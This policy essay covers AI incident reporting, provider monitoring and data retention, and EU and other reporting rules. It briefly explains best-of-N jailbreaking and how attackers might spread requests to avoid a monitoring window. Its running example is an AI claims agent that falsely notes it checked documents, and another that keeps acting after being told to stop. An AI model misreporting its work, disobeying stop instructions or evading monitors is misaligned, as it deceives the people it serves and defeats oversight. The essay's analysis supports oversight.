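Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. When a hospital runs such an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives no transcripts, error reports, or even a count of requests. It may not know that the hospital uses the model. If the hospital rents the model from a hosting company, the host may see the traffic, but it did not build the model and may be unable to correct it. Stricter monitoring by providers would give secretive companies a reason to switch to open-weight models, though running one well takes money and skilled staff.

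### The dispute over data retention in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and replies for its most capable models be kept for 30 days. The rule applied to Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, a more widely released version of the same model with extra safeguards. It made no difference to customers whose data Anthropic already kept, but customers with zero data retention had to give it up to use the new models.

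Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each variation may look like a harmless failure. Larger operations, such as espionage by a government, can also look innocent when each request is viewed alone.

Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. When software flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

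Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models and did not want to expose its private questions. Companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that they understood the security argument but found the rule hard to accommodate. Letting another company hold their sensitive data would require them to notify all their customers and change contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that in Europe they would also have had difficulty reconciling the rule with data protection law and with the rules on health and financial records.

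In an August risk report, Anthropic called data retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but predicted that customers would dislike it and that it could seriously hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes that passage and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was not adopting the same requirement.

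On 19 August, OpenAI announced that customers could keep zero data retention on its most capable models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts Anthropic's premise that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, but proposes that software look for them without OpenAI's staff seeing the text.

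*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes the mechanism, based on OpenAI's guide for customers. When a classifier flags an interaction as suspicious, or the system samples one, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they must stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of these records but no copies. Its software can examine related records together. If it finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to restrict the customer's access, and the customer can share the content if it wants to appeal.

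OpenAI also offers a version in which it stores the encrypted content on its own servers. According to the August announcement, the customer controls the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This system lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic. The software sends alerts to the customer, and no one at Anthropic needs to review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses.

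| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or with some cloud companies that resell its models | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider by default; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
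| What automated review looks for | Misuse spread over many requests, such as espionage and extortion | Misuse spread over related interactions, and agents that exceed what the user intended | Serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological attacks, and signs of stolen credentials |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer |
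| Who may read the content | Approved Anthropic reviewers, after a flag | The customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |

Anthropic lets customers decide separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. The last column describes a customer that has chosen all three.

Both systems have since become available. According to Convective, OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September. OpenAI now refers customers to a technical white paper on it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers.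 Support for customers who buy through Microsoft is still to come.

The beta also weakens the argument that model providers can see everything. Pogorelec reports that when a customer buys Claude through Bedrock or Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. The cloud company, not Anthropic, therefore monitors the model for those customers.

The episode lasted less than three months, from the June rule to the September retreat. It suggests that a single provider can't insist on seeing much more than its rivals do, at least while large customers can switch providers.

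### Alerts go to the company with least reason to report

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, described the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI in August as being about where the evidence should be kept. According to Gogia in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer holds both. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a copy of the alert going to Anthropic, a regulator or anyone else.

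Alerting the customer is sensible when credentials are stolen, because the customer wants to catch the thief and can cancel the credentials. It works less well when the alert concerns the customer's own AI system. The insurer has good reason to fix an agent that writes false notes, but like any deployer, it also has reasons to keep quiet: lawsuits, its reputation, its contracts and its regulator.

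Even so, alerts could do a lot of good inside the company. In the invented funnel for the insurer, nobody noticed 700 of the 1,000 wrong closures. Suppose that a provider's software could recognise such closures and that, with its alerts, the insurer noticed 90% of them, attributed 90% of those to the AI and recorded every one it attributed. The insurer would then have a record of 810 wrong closures instead of 90. If it reported as rarely as before, outsiders would hear of about 20 instead of two, which is still only about one in forty of those the insurer had recorded.

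A company with 810 documented failures might report a smaller share of them than one with 90, because it has more to lose from disclosure. But it would also find it harder to claim that it didn't know about them. Anthropic's alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or replies, and customers can feed them into the software that their security teams use to track threats. If a court or supervisor later asked for these alerts, it would get a list of what the provider's software had flagged and when, even if the transcripts were gone.

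The retained data might also be useful to a court. In 2025 the court hearing the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. The newer systems put up to 30 days of records in the customer's storage, so an insurer that wanted no transcripts at all might now have some. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against the provider could reach these records. Suing the customer is the more obvious route, since the records are in its own account.

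Someone also has to read the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that regulated companies will now have to use their own staff for this. Those staff will probably be security specialists, who can recognize an intrusion but may not know how the company handles plumbing claims.

### The software looks mainly for serious misuse

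All the announcements concentrate on people who abuse a model and on agents that do something drastic. Anthropic names attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, stolen or leaked credentials, and agents that act destructively on their own. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get into an internal database. These are important to catch, but most failures in a back office will be much less dramatic.

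One of OpenAI's examples, an agent that continues to act after being told to stop, is closer to ordinary misbehaviour. This could easily happen at an insurer if a handler told the agent to stop paying claims from a certain postcode and it carried on. No attacker would be involved, and the payments might all be small. The example suggests that OpenAI at least intends to look for agents that disobey their users, whether or not the result is dangerous.

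Here is how the announced targets apply to the insurer:

| What happens | What would reveal it | Among the announced targets? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the insurer's stolen credentials to plan attacks | Traffic over days or weeks | Yes |
| The agent breaks into a database that it has no permission to use | The session | Yes |
| The agent keeps paying claims after a handler tells it to stop | The session | Yes, in OpenAI's example |
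| The agent notes that it checked documents it never opened | The session | Not mentioned |
| The agent misreads a policy and closes valid claims | The session, the policy and some knowledge of insurance | Not mentioned |
| The agent closes a valid claim because the invoice never reached the file | The customer's account of events | No, and the provider's data could not show it |

A provider could look for the false note using data it already processes. The session contains a list of the attachments, a record of the files the agent opened and the text of its note. Software can compare these without any information about whether the claim was valid or what the insurer's policy covers. The same check would work for a hospital agent that reports having read a patient's test results, or a law firm's agent that reports having read every contract in a folder.

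A misread policy is much harder to spot. The provider would need to understand each customer's business about as well as the customer does, and to second-guess decisions the customer may have made on purpose. For example, an insurer might have told its agent to close any claim that still has no invoice after 14 days. An outsider could mistake this for a failure, though it is the insurer's policy, perhaps an unfair one.

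Providers may already search for more than they have announced. As of August, neither company had published the exact criteria its software uses, and Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of its monitoring window. Some of this secrecy makes sense, because an attacker who knew the window could spread requests over a longer period. But an agent that writes false notes isn't trying to wait out a monitoring window, so secrecy does little to catch it. Providers could say whether they look for such failures without helping attackers much.

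### What full context can reveal

OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents gives an idea of what is technically possible. When OpenAI described the system in spring 2026, it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. For each session, it could read everything the agent had seen and done, as well as the agent's written reasoning. The system sent more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

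OpenAI gave examples of four kinds of misaligned behaviour that the monitor had found, and reported no cases of sabotage or scheming. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, plus behaviour that none of them had reported. That is encouraging for the view that providers should watch for failures that deployers miss. It's a fairly weak test, though, because the employees could have overlooked the same things as the monitor. A monitor from the same family of models as the agent may also share some of the agent's blind spots. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been late to discover some of their own agents' actions.

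Most of this could work for an insurer's claims agent too. The provider's software can read the whole session, including the model's reasoning, while it processes the requests. But when OpenAI watches its own staff, it can also have a person read the flagged session and ask the employee what the agent was supposed to do. Under the new designs, only the customer can do either. The provider would have to rely on the software's assessment or on what the customer chose to share.

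Cost may be another obstacle. A strong model that reads every session in full could use nearly as much computing power as the agent itself. OpenAI has a reason to pay for that internally, because a misbehaving agent could damage its own systems. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but someone would have to pay if the company extended the search from rare, serious threats to everyday bad work.

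### Confidentiality and the case for publishing totals

The customers' objections to monitoring are reasonable. A hospital's prompts contain patients' histories, and a bank's may mention a confidential merger. A law firm's client can lose the legal protection for a lawyer's advice if the firm discloses it to outsiders. Many companies must also follow rules about which of their own employees may see certain files. Help Net Security interpreted the customers as objecting to review by Anthropic's staff, but not to review itself.

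The new designs address these concerns, but they also remove the one outsider who might have read a transcript and recognised a failure. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer who opened a flagged session could have noticed that the agent was lying about its work. But the session would have been flagged only if it looked like misuse, and the reviewer would have had no obvious duty to tell the insurance supervisor. So the June rule wouldn't have revealed many wrong closures either. The September change gave customers more privacy and probably did little to reduce what outsiders could learn about ordinary failures.

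Providers could publish totals without giving up any of this privacy. For every million sessions, a provider might report how many its software flagged, broken down by industry, type of failure and severity. OpenAI already receives the category and severity of each alert under Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic has long kept classifier results without the text. Both companies therefore have some of the necessary numbers for the types of misuse they monitor, but they would have to add categories such as false reports of completed work.

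Such totals would fill the largest gap in the public record, the lack of data on how much people use the systems. A provider can count both flags and sessions, at least for the traffic it processes. It could also compare the weeks before and after an update, as in the example of the 500 insurers, without identifying any customers.

Totals have drawbacks too. In a small industry, they could reveal which company had a problem. If only two stock exchanges use a certain model, the one without the problem will know that the other had it. Totals would also leave out open-weight models run on private machines and perhaps the traffic that cloud companies monitor themselves. And because many flags are false alarms, someone has to check a sample before the totals mean much. Customers could do this and return only the number of correct and incorrect flags, but they might not do it carefully, or at all.

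The harder problem is that a provider would be assessing its own product. If it published a high rate of false notes, its rivals' sales staff could quote it. It could lower the published rate without lying by choosing a stricter definition or a higher threshold. In the search of users' posts on X, raising the minimum score by one point would have removed nearly three-quarters of the incidents.

Providers sometimes publish unflattering results, including many of the cases in METR's register, but those mostly concern the providers' own tests and staff. Data on how badly a model does a customer's work would embarrass both the customer and the provider, so both would prefer to keep it private.

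Outside checks could make the totals more believable. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. If such assessors could also run the monitoring software on a known set of sessions, they could measure how many false notes it misses, which a provider's own statistics would not show.

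Technology may also help with trust. At a conference of the computing association USENIX, the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argued for tools such as remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a distant computer is running. A bank could then check that only the agreed monitoring program had read its data, and a regulator could check that the provider had not secretly replaced that program with a more lenient one. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems still to solve. Updates seem especially difficult because providers will want to improve their monitors often, and each change makes new totals harder to compare with old ones.

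A provider could also tell regulators about failures other than the serious incidents that some laws already require it to report. Naming individual customers would drive many of them to a competitor or to open-weight models, unless every provider had to do the same. Customers would accept a warning without names much more easily. In the example of the 500 insurers, the provider could tell insurance supervisors that false file notes had become about five times as common among claims agents since a certain update. The provider would not know which claims had gone unpaid as a result, but a supervisor could demand the files and find out.

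## The view that existing sector regulators should collect the reports

Bank, insurance, medicines and workplace regulators already supervise many of the companies that use AI, and they can demand files without the company's agreement. They also understand the industries they supervise. An insurance supervisor, unlike a model provider, can work out whether a policy covered the damage and what the insurer owed the customer.

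Relying on these regulators would save time too, since they already have staff, legal powers and a list of the companies they supervise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers AI rules in places without a leading AI developer, including the EU. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies involved existed before they had a role in AI.

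Financial regulators seem to be especially influential. None of the five financial documents in the study creates a legal duty, yet Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of the documents' 21 provisions as enforceable. They reason that if a firm ignores its supervisor's advice, the supervisor will probably raise it at their next meeting. For example, the German financial supervisor BaFin's guidance on the technology risks of AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), states that it is optional and sets no supervisory expectations. A law firm's summary, Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), still presents the guidance as expectations and advises financial firms to reassess how they report incidents.

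### Waiting for reports and demanding records

A regulator that waits for reports learns only what a company has noticed, understood, written down and sent. By demanding records, the regulator can find failures the company missed, provided the records exist.

Regulators get information from companies through examinations, inspections and subpoenas. In an examination, a supervisor's staff review a company's books and systems on a regular schedule, whether or not they suspect anything. US law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. An inspection is usually a shorter visit to a particular site, often after an accident or complaint. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and a court can enforce it.

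The difference matters greatly for the insurer's wrong closures. Suppose its agent handled 8,000 claims over five months and wrongly closed 1,000 of them (the insurer's figures are still invented). An examiner who properly checks 100 of the 8,000, picked at random, should find about a dozen wrong closures. The chance of finding none is less than one in 500,000. But if the agent had wrongly closed only one claim in a thousand, the same sample would have about a 10% chance of containing any. The examiner would also have to open the attachments rather than rely on the agent's notes, in which it claimed to have checked everything.

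In December 2023 the NAIC, the national association of US insurance supervisors, adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*. It lists documents that a supervisor may request during an investigation or examination, including an insurer's contracts with AI vendors. Medicines regulators could run a similar check on a drug company that uses an AI model to sort reports of side effects. An inspector could compare the patients' and doctors' original messages with what the model passed on.

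EU law helps by requiring financial firms to keep records that a supervisor can ask for. According to the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, firms must record all incidents involving information and communication technology (ICT), including those too small to report. BaFin says firms must also produce, on request, a report on the latest review of how they manage ICT risks, including the weaknesses it found.

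Demanding records has two drawbacks. Examiners have limited time, and most of them were hired to assess loans or reserves, not AI agents. They also tend not to share what they find. US bank examination reports are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. If an examiner discovered that a widely used model writes false file notes, the provider and other companies using the model might never hear about it.

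### What a European financial firm has to report

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other kinds of financial firm since 17 January 2025. It covers their ICT systems, and BaFin counts AI systems among these. BaFin also says that insurers use AI to pay small claims automatically, so the imaginary claims agent is close to current practice.

A firm first has to decide whether an event is an "ICT-related incident". DORA defines this as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of the firm's systems and harms its data or services. EU law uses "security" to mean a system's ability to withstand any event that could compromise its data or services, not only hacking. An agent that runs smoothly but makes bad decisions still fits the definition less clearly than a crashed server does.

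National supervisors have already disagreed about the definition. BaFin asked whether it covers attacks in which criminals trick a bank's customers into revealing their passwords. The European Banking Authority's official answer, *Classification of phishing-attacks as a reportable major ICT-related incident*, is that such an attack counts only if it affects services the firm provides, directly or through a supplier. Handling claims is one of an insurer's main services, so by this reasoning the wrongly closed claims probably count.

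Firms have to report only "major" incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines an incident as major if it meets two conditions. It must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorisation. It must also either involve a malicious intruder who could cause data losses or meet at least two of six thresholds. The table shows how the thresholds apply to the 1,000 wrong closures, assuming that the insurer knows about all of them and operates in one country with 200,000 home insurance customers.

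| Criterion | Threshold, in short | The 1,000 wrong closures |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | More than 10% of customers using the service, or more than 100,000 customers; similar limits for transactions and business partners | Met if the users are the 8,000 people who claimed (12.5%), but not if they are all 200,000 customers (0.5%) |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different customers, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a serious loss of customers | Probably met, through complaints |
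| Duration | Longer than 24 hours, or over two hours of downtime for critical systems | Met, after five months |
| Geography | Impact in two or more EU countries | Not met |
| Data | Loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms the firm's objectives or compliance | Arguable |
| Cost | More than €100,000 | Met if rechecking the 8,000 files costs €20 each |

The incident's duration and the complaints would probably be enough to classify it as major. The data criterion is harder to apply. The regulation describes a loss of integrity as a "non-authorised modification" that makes data inaccurate or incomplete. The insurer authorised the agent to write notes, though presumably not false ones. Authenticity may be a better fit, because it depends on whether the source of the data is trustworthy, and nobody can rely on this agent's notes any more.

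Staff time spent on an incident counts towards the cost criterion's €100,000 threshold, so an insurer that rechecks every file is more likely to exceed it than one that doesn't investigate. The unpaid claims themselves might not count, since the insurer owed that money anyway.

The insurer would not know about all 1,000. In the earlier funnel, it recorded only 90 closures as the agent's mistakes. If staff treated these as 90 separate errors, each would affect one customer and probably meet only the duration threshold. But DORA requires firms to check every month for recurring incidents, which are those that have happened at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. If these would be major when taken together, the firm must report them as one major incident.

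The 90 closures would probably pass this test because they lasted a long time and led to complaints from different customers. The supervisor would then receive a single report covering the 90 cases and could demand the other 7,910 files. The rule is probably DORA's most useful one for AI failures, which often consist of the same small mistake made many times. The smallest firms are exempt from it.

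The firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours after the first notification, and a final report explaining the root cause is due within another month. If the firm recognises only later that an incident is major, it has four hours from that point. But the firm itself decides whether an incident is major, so if the insurer never connects the 90 closures, it has no major incident to report.

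Suppose instead that the agent deletes a database and customers can't file claims online for three hours. The outage would meet the downtime threshold, and also the customer threshold if it affected more than 10% of the people using the service. The insurer could hardly dispute this, and its customers would have noticed the outage within minutes.

### The first official figures

The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial supervisors, published the first statistics in June 2026 in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents*. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 for each firm that DORA covers. Banks accounted for more than 60% of the incidents. Firms labelled 51% of incidents as system failures and 10% as cybersecurity incidents, and could choose more than one label. Nearly a third of incidents originated with a third party, such as an ICT supplier.

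The vast majority of incidents qualified as major because of their duration or downtime, or the number of customers, business partners and transactions affected. Reputation was a factor in only about 16%. This suggests that the system mainly catches outages. The insurer's wrong closures would have to be reported on one of the less common grounds, though these figures don't prove that firms overlook less visible failures.

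These statistics don't show how many of the 3,383 incidents involved an AI system. The report and the accompanying announcement, ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), mention AI only as a tool that attackers might use.

This is because the reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) has 76 fields, and none is specifically for AI. Firms choose the root cause from five broad categories (malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events) and then from more detailed lists. The insurer could plausibly file its agent's false notes under "software performance", under insufficient monitoring or, if it blamed the model's provider, under third-party failures. Insurers with the same fault could therefore report different causes.

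The form does have free-text fields, where firms must describe the root cause and any affected software, including the version and the supplier's name where available. Some of the 3,383 reports may mention an AI model, and supervisors could search for those that do. They would still miss any AI failure that the firm blamed on a clerk or a bad upload.

An extra field would not produce good data immediately. The European Supervisory Authorities left out about 15% of the incidents firms notified in 2025 because the firms had not filed a final report by the cutoff date. Another 15% or so left the cost field empty, and some firms entered dates instead of the amount of money they had recovered. If firms make these mistakes with money, they will probably do worse with a question about whether a model contributed to a failure.

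### Korea's early trigger and India's tolerance

Schwab and colleagues describe Korean guidelines from 2026 that call for financial companies to notify their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. DORA requires a report only after an incident has had an actual adverse impact. The Korean reports go through the system that financial firms already use for other incidents.

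The guidelines are voluntary, however, and carry no penalty. They also cover only incidents that could threaten the wider financial system. A few hundred unpaid plumbing claims at one insurer would not do that. The same fault at hundreds of insurers might, but each insurer would know only about its own claims.

India's proposal addresses companies' fear of their regulator. In 2025 a committee set up by the central bank published the FREE-AI report on AI in finance. It recommends that supervisors take a "tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure" of AI incidents. The committee can only recommend this, and a supervisor could promise leniency only about its own penalties, so the insurer's customers could still sue. But a company that worries more about its supervisor than about customer lawsuits might well report more.

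### Medical devices and the rest of the hospital

Health regulators have collected reports about AI products for longer. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on AI-enabled devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. It found 943 reports for 823 devices, with over 98% of the reports concerning fewer than five devices. The other 800 or so devices together had fewer than 20 reports. Most of these devices may be safe or rarely used, but doctors may also not recognise a wrong output as a device problem. The reporting categories suit equipment that breaks,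 whereas a model can become less accurate without breaking, because the patients have changed.

Many reports also contain too little information about the AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 of them for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged 108 potentially related to the AI and could not tell whether another 148 were. Even a regulator with a dedicated database, mandatory reporting and a list of AI-enabled products often can't determine whether the AI was at fault.

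Much of the AI in a hospital is outside this system. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, and providers of general-purpose models do not usually sell them for diagnosing patients. In 2016 Congress also excluded software for administrative support in health facilities, such as billing and scheduling. If a hospital's model books an urgent appointment for the wrong month, the delay could hurt the patient as much as a misread scan would, but the device rules would not require a report. Hospital inspectors could ask for the booking records if they had a reason to look.

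### Companies without a supervisor

Retailers, logistics companies and marketing agencies have no regulator that routinely examines how well they do their work. Workplace inspectors can visit a warehouse, but their job is to protect the staff. They would investigate a robot that hit someone, but not an AI agent that sent parcels to the wrong addresses.

Consumer and data protection authorities cover almost every industry and can often compel companies to produce documents. However, they tend to start from complaints or news stories, so they usually depend on somebody else noticing the problem. Law firms' regulators mostly work this way too. Even a bank's financial supervisor is unlikely to check the model that ranks job applicants. This lack of checks on office uses of AI is the most serious weakness of relying on sector regulators, because much AI use is ordinary office work.

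Existing reporting rules also reflect older concerns. Schwab and colleagues warn that an AI incident with no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not trigger any duty to report, however severe it is. That looks slightly too pessimistic for EU finance, where a long-running fault and repeated complaints can be enough, but it seems right for most other places. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane similarly concludes that the reports British regulators collect will probably not capture new kinds of harm from the most advanced AI.

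Regulators also rarely combine what they know. Suppose an update to a model causes agents to write false notes at an insurer, a hospital and a parcel company. The insurance supervisor might hear about the first case and a health inspector about the second, but probably no regulator would learn of the third. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of their twenty jurisdictions whose job is to put such cases together.

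EU financial regulators already share reports within their sector. National supervisors pass them to the EU authorities, and supervisors in other affected countries receive the same details without anonymisation. A supplier can also file one combined report for several firms in the same country if the national supervisor allows it. The vendor of the claims agent could report a fault at ten insurers this way, but only if each insurer had classified the incident as major.

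### A shared AI field and a central analyst

The simplest improvement would be to add the same few questions about AI to every regulator's form. Companies could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether an AI system was involved, and give the model, its version and the task it was doing. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has made a similar change to its existing system. According to Schwab and colleagues, it tells firms to file a report when a suspicion involves generative AI or deepfakes, and can retrieve those reports separately.

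A new field on the form for major incidents would describe only events that companies already had to report. The field might be more useful in the internal records that EU financial firms must keep of all their ICT incidents. A supervisor could then ask every insurer for its AI entries, including those too small to report.

Someone would also have to read the reports from different sectors together. Shaffer Shane recommends that the UK's technology department build a team to monitor and investigate AI incidents, which could eventually collect reports from all British regulators. The workload looks manageable, since DORA's 3,383 major incidents, from the whole EU financial sector, come to about 14 per working day. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, but an analyst would not need companies' names to notice that the same version of a model was causing similar trouble in insurance and health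 care.

DORA may also help supervisors find out which firms use which AI systems. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with ICT suppliers, and the European Supervisory Authorities plan to analyse these registers alongside the incident reports. If an insurer buys its AI agent from a vendor, the register may not show which model the agent runs on, but it would give supervisors a list of suppliers to start from.

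Supervisors could also investigate a question without waiting for reports. If a provider warned that false file notes had become more common, an insurance supervisor could demand 100 randomly chosen claims from each of 20 insurers. If the agents had written false notes in 1% of these claims, the 2,000 files would contain about 20 false notes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly half a percentage point. At half an hour per file, the review would take one examiner about seven months. The supervisor could publish the rate without naming the insurers.

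## The view that the law should oblige companies using AI to report

Sector regulators cover banks, insurers and hospitals far better than retailers and marketing agencies, and their forms rarely include questions about AI. A general law could fill both gaps. It would define which AI failures a company must report, to whom and how soon, and would penalise companies that did not comply.

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that it would treat all companies alike. A company that voluntarily reports its AI failures takes risks that its silent rivals avoid. If every company had to report, honesty would not put any of them at a disadvantage.

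### Who is calling for compulsion

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) makes a detailed case for a legal duty to report. The paper, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how US health care, transport and cybersecurity collect incident reports. In health care, Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting misses incidents, perhaps because organisations have little incentive to report. States had also adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it hard to combine their figures.

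Under Dixon and Frase's "hybrid" system, companies would have to report some incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could also report harm. One national authority would set minimum requirements, which agencies would adapt to their own industries. An independent board would investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for US plane crashes. They also suggest exploring an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, which would be especially useful when an agent's account of its work is false.

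They left open which companies and incidents the duty should cover. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the pair later argued for compulsory reporting of all incidents, however minor, and of near misses.

Unlike CSET, three other organisations that support incident reporting don't clearly call for a general legal duty to report. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a national hub to which companies, researchers and the public could report voluntarily. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same proposal. In Britain, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concentrates on the government's ability to gather and investigate reports.

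The proposals also differ on who should receive the reports and who may read them. Dixon and Frase would accept any independent outside body, such as a government agency or a professional association, and stress transparency. The American hub would probably belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. Government agencies would see more of the hub's data than the public would, and people who report could choose to give their names only to its staff. Shaffer Shane prefers a team in the UK's technology department. A confidential hub would make reporting less risky, but a company could still avoid the risk entirely by not reporting.

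### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identified seven choices that designers have to make. The table applies them to an imaginary retailer whose AI agent deletes customer records by mistake and reports that it has done its job.

| Choice | Options | What it means for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
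| Goal | Helping others learn, or holding companies responsible | Others need to know the agent's instructions and permissions; a regulator also needs to know who lost what |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or third parties; a regulator or another body | The retailer has the logs, the vendor knows how the agent works, and each customer knows only about one account |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A form about security may not fit, because nobody broke in |
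| How far the risk went | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | If a backup restores every record, the deletion may be only a near miss |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | The retailer has little reason to volunteer |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | A regulator needs the name; rivals using the same agent do not |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing could warn the vendor's other customers; an audit could find further deletions |

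The goal of a reporting system limits most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both goals, because companies are less candid when they might be fined. Compulsory systems usually aim at accountability. They require companies to report serious harm to a regulator, which can then take action. If the retailer had a good backup, such a system would probably receive no report, even though the same agent might be working at a shop that has no backup.

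Wei and Heim therefore suggest that different goals may need separate systems. The retailer might send a short compulsory notice to a regulator and a fuller account to a body that cannot punish the retailer. Whether a customer's lawyer could obtain the fuller account would then matter a great deal.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to report, but its main reporting rules cover only "high-risk" AI systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for sensitive uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents do not necessarily qualify as high-risk.

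A home insurer's AI claims agent probably doesn't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A bank's fraud screening probably doesn't either, because the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A system that ranks the bank's job applicants is usually high-risk.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

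- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

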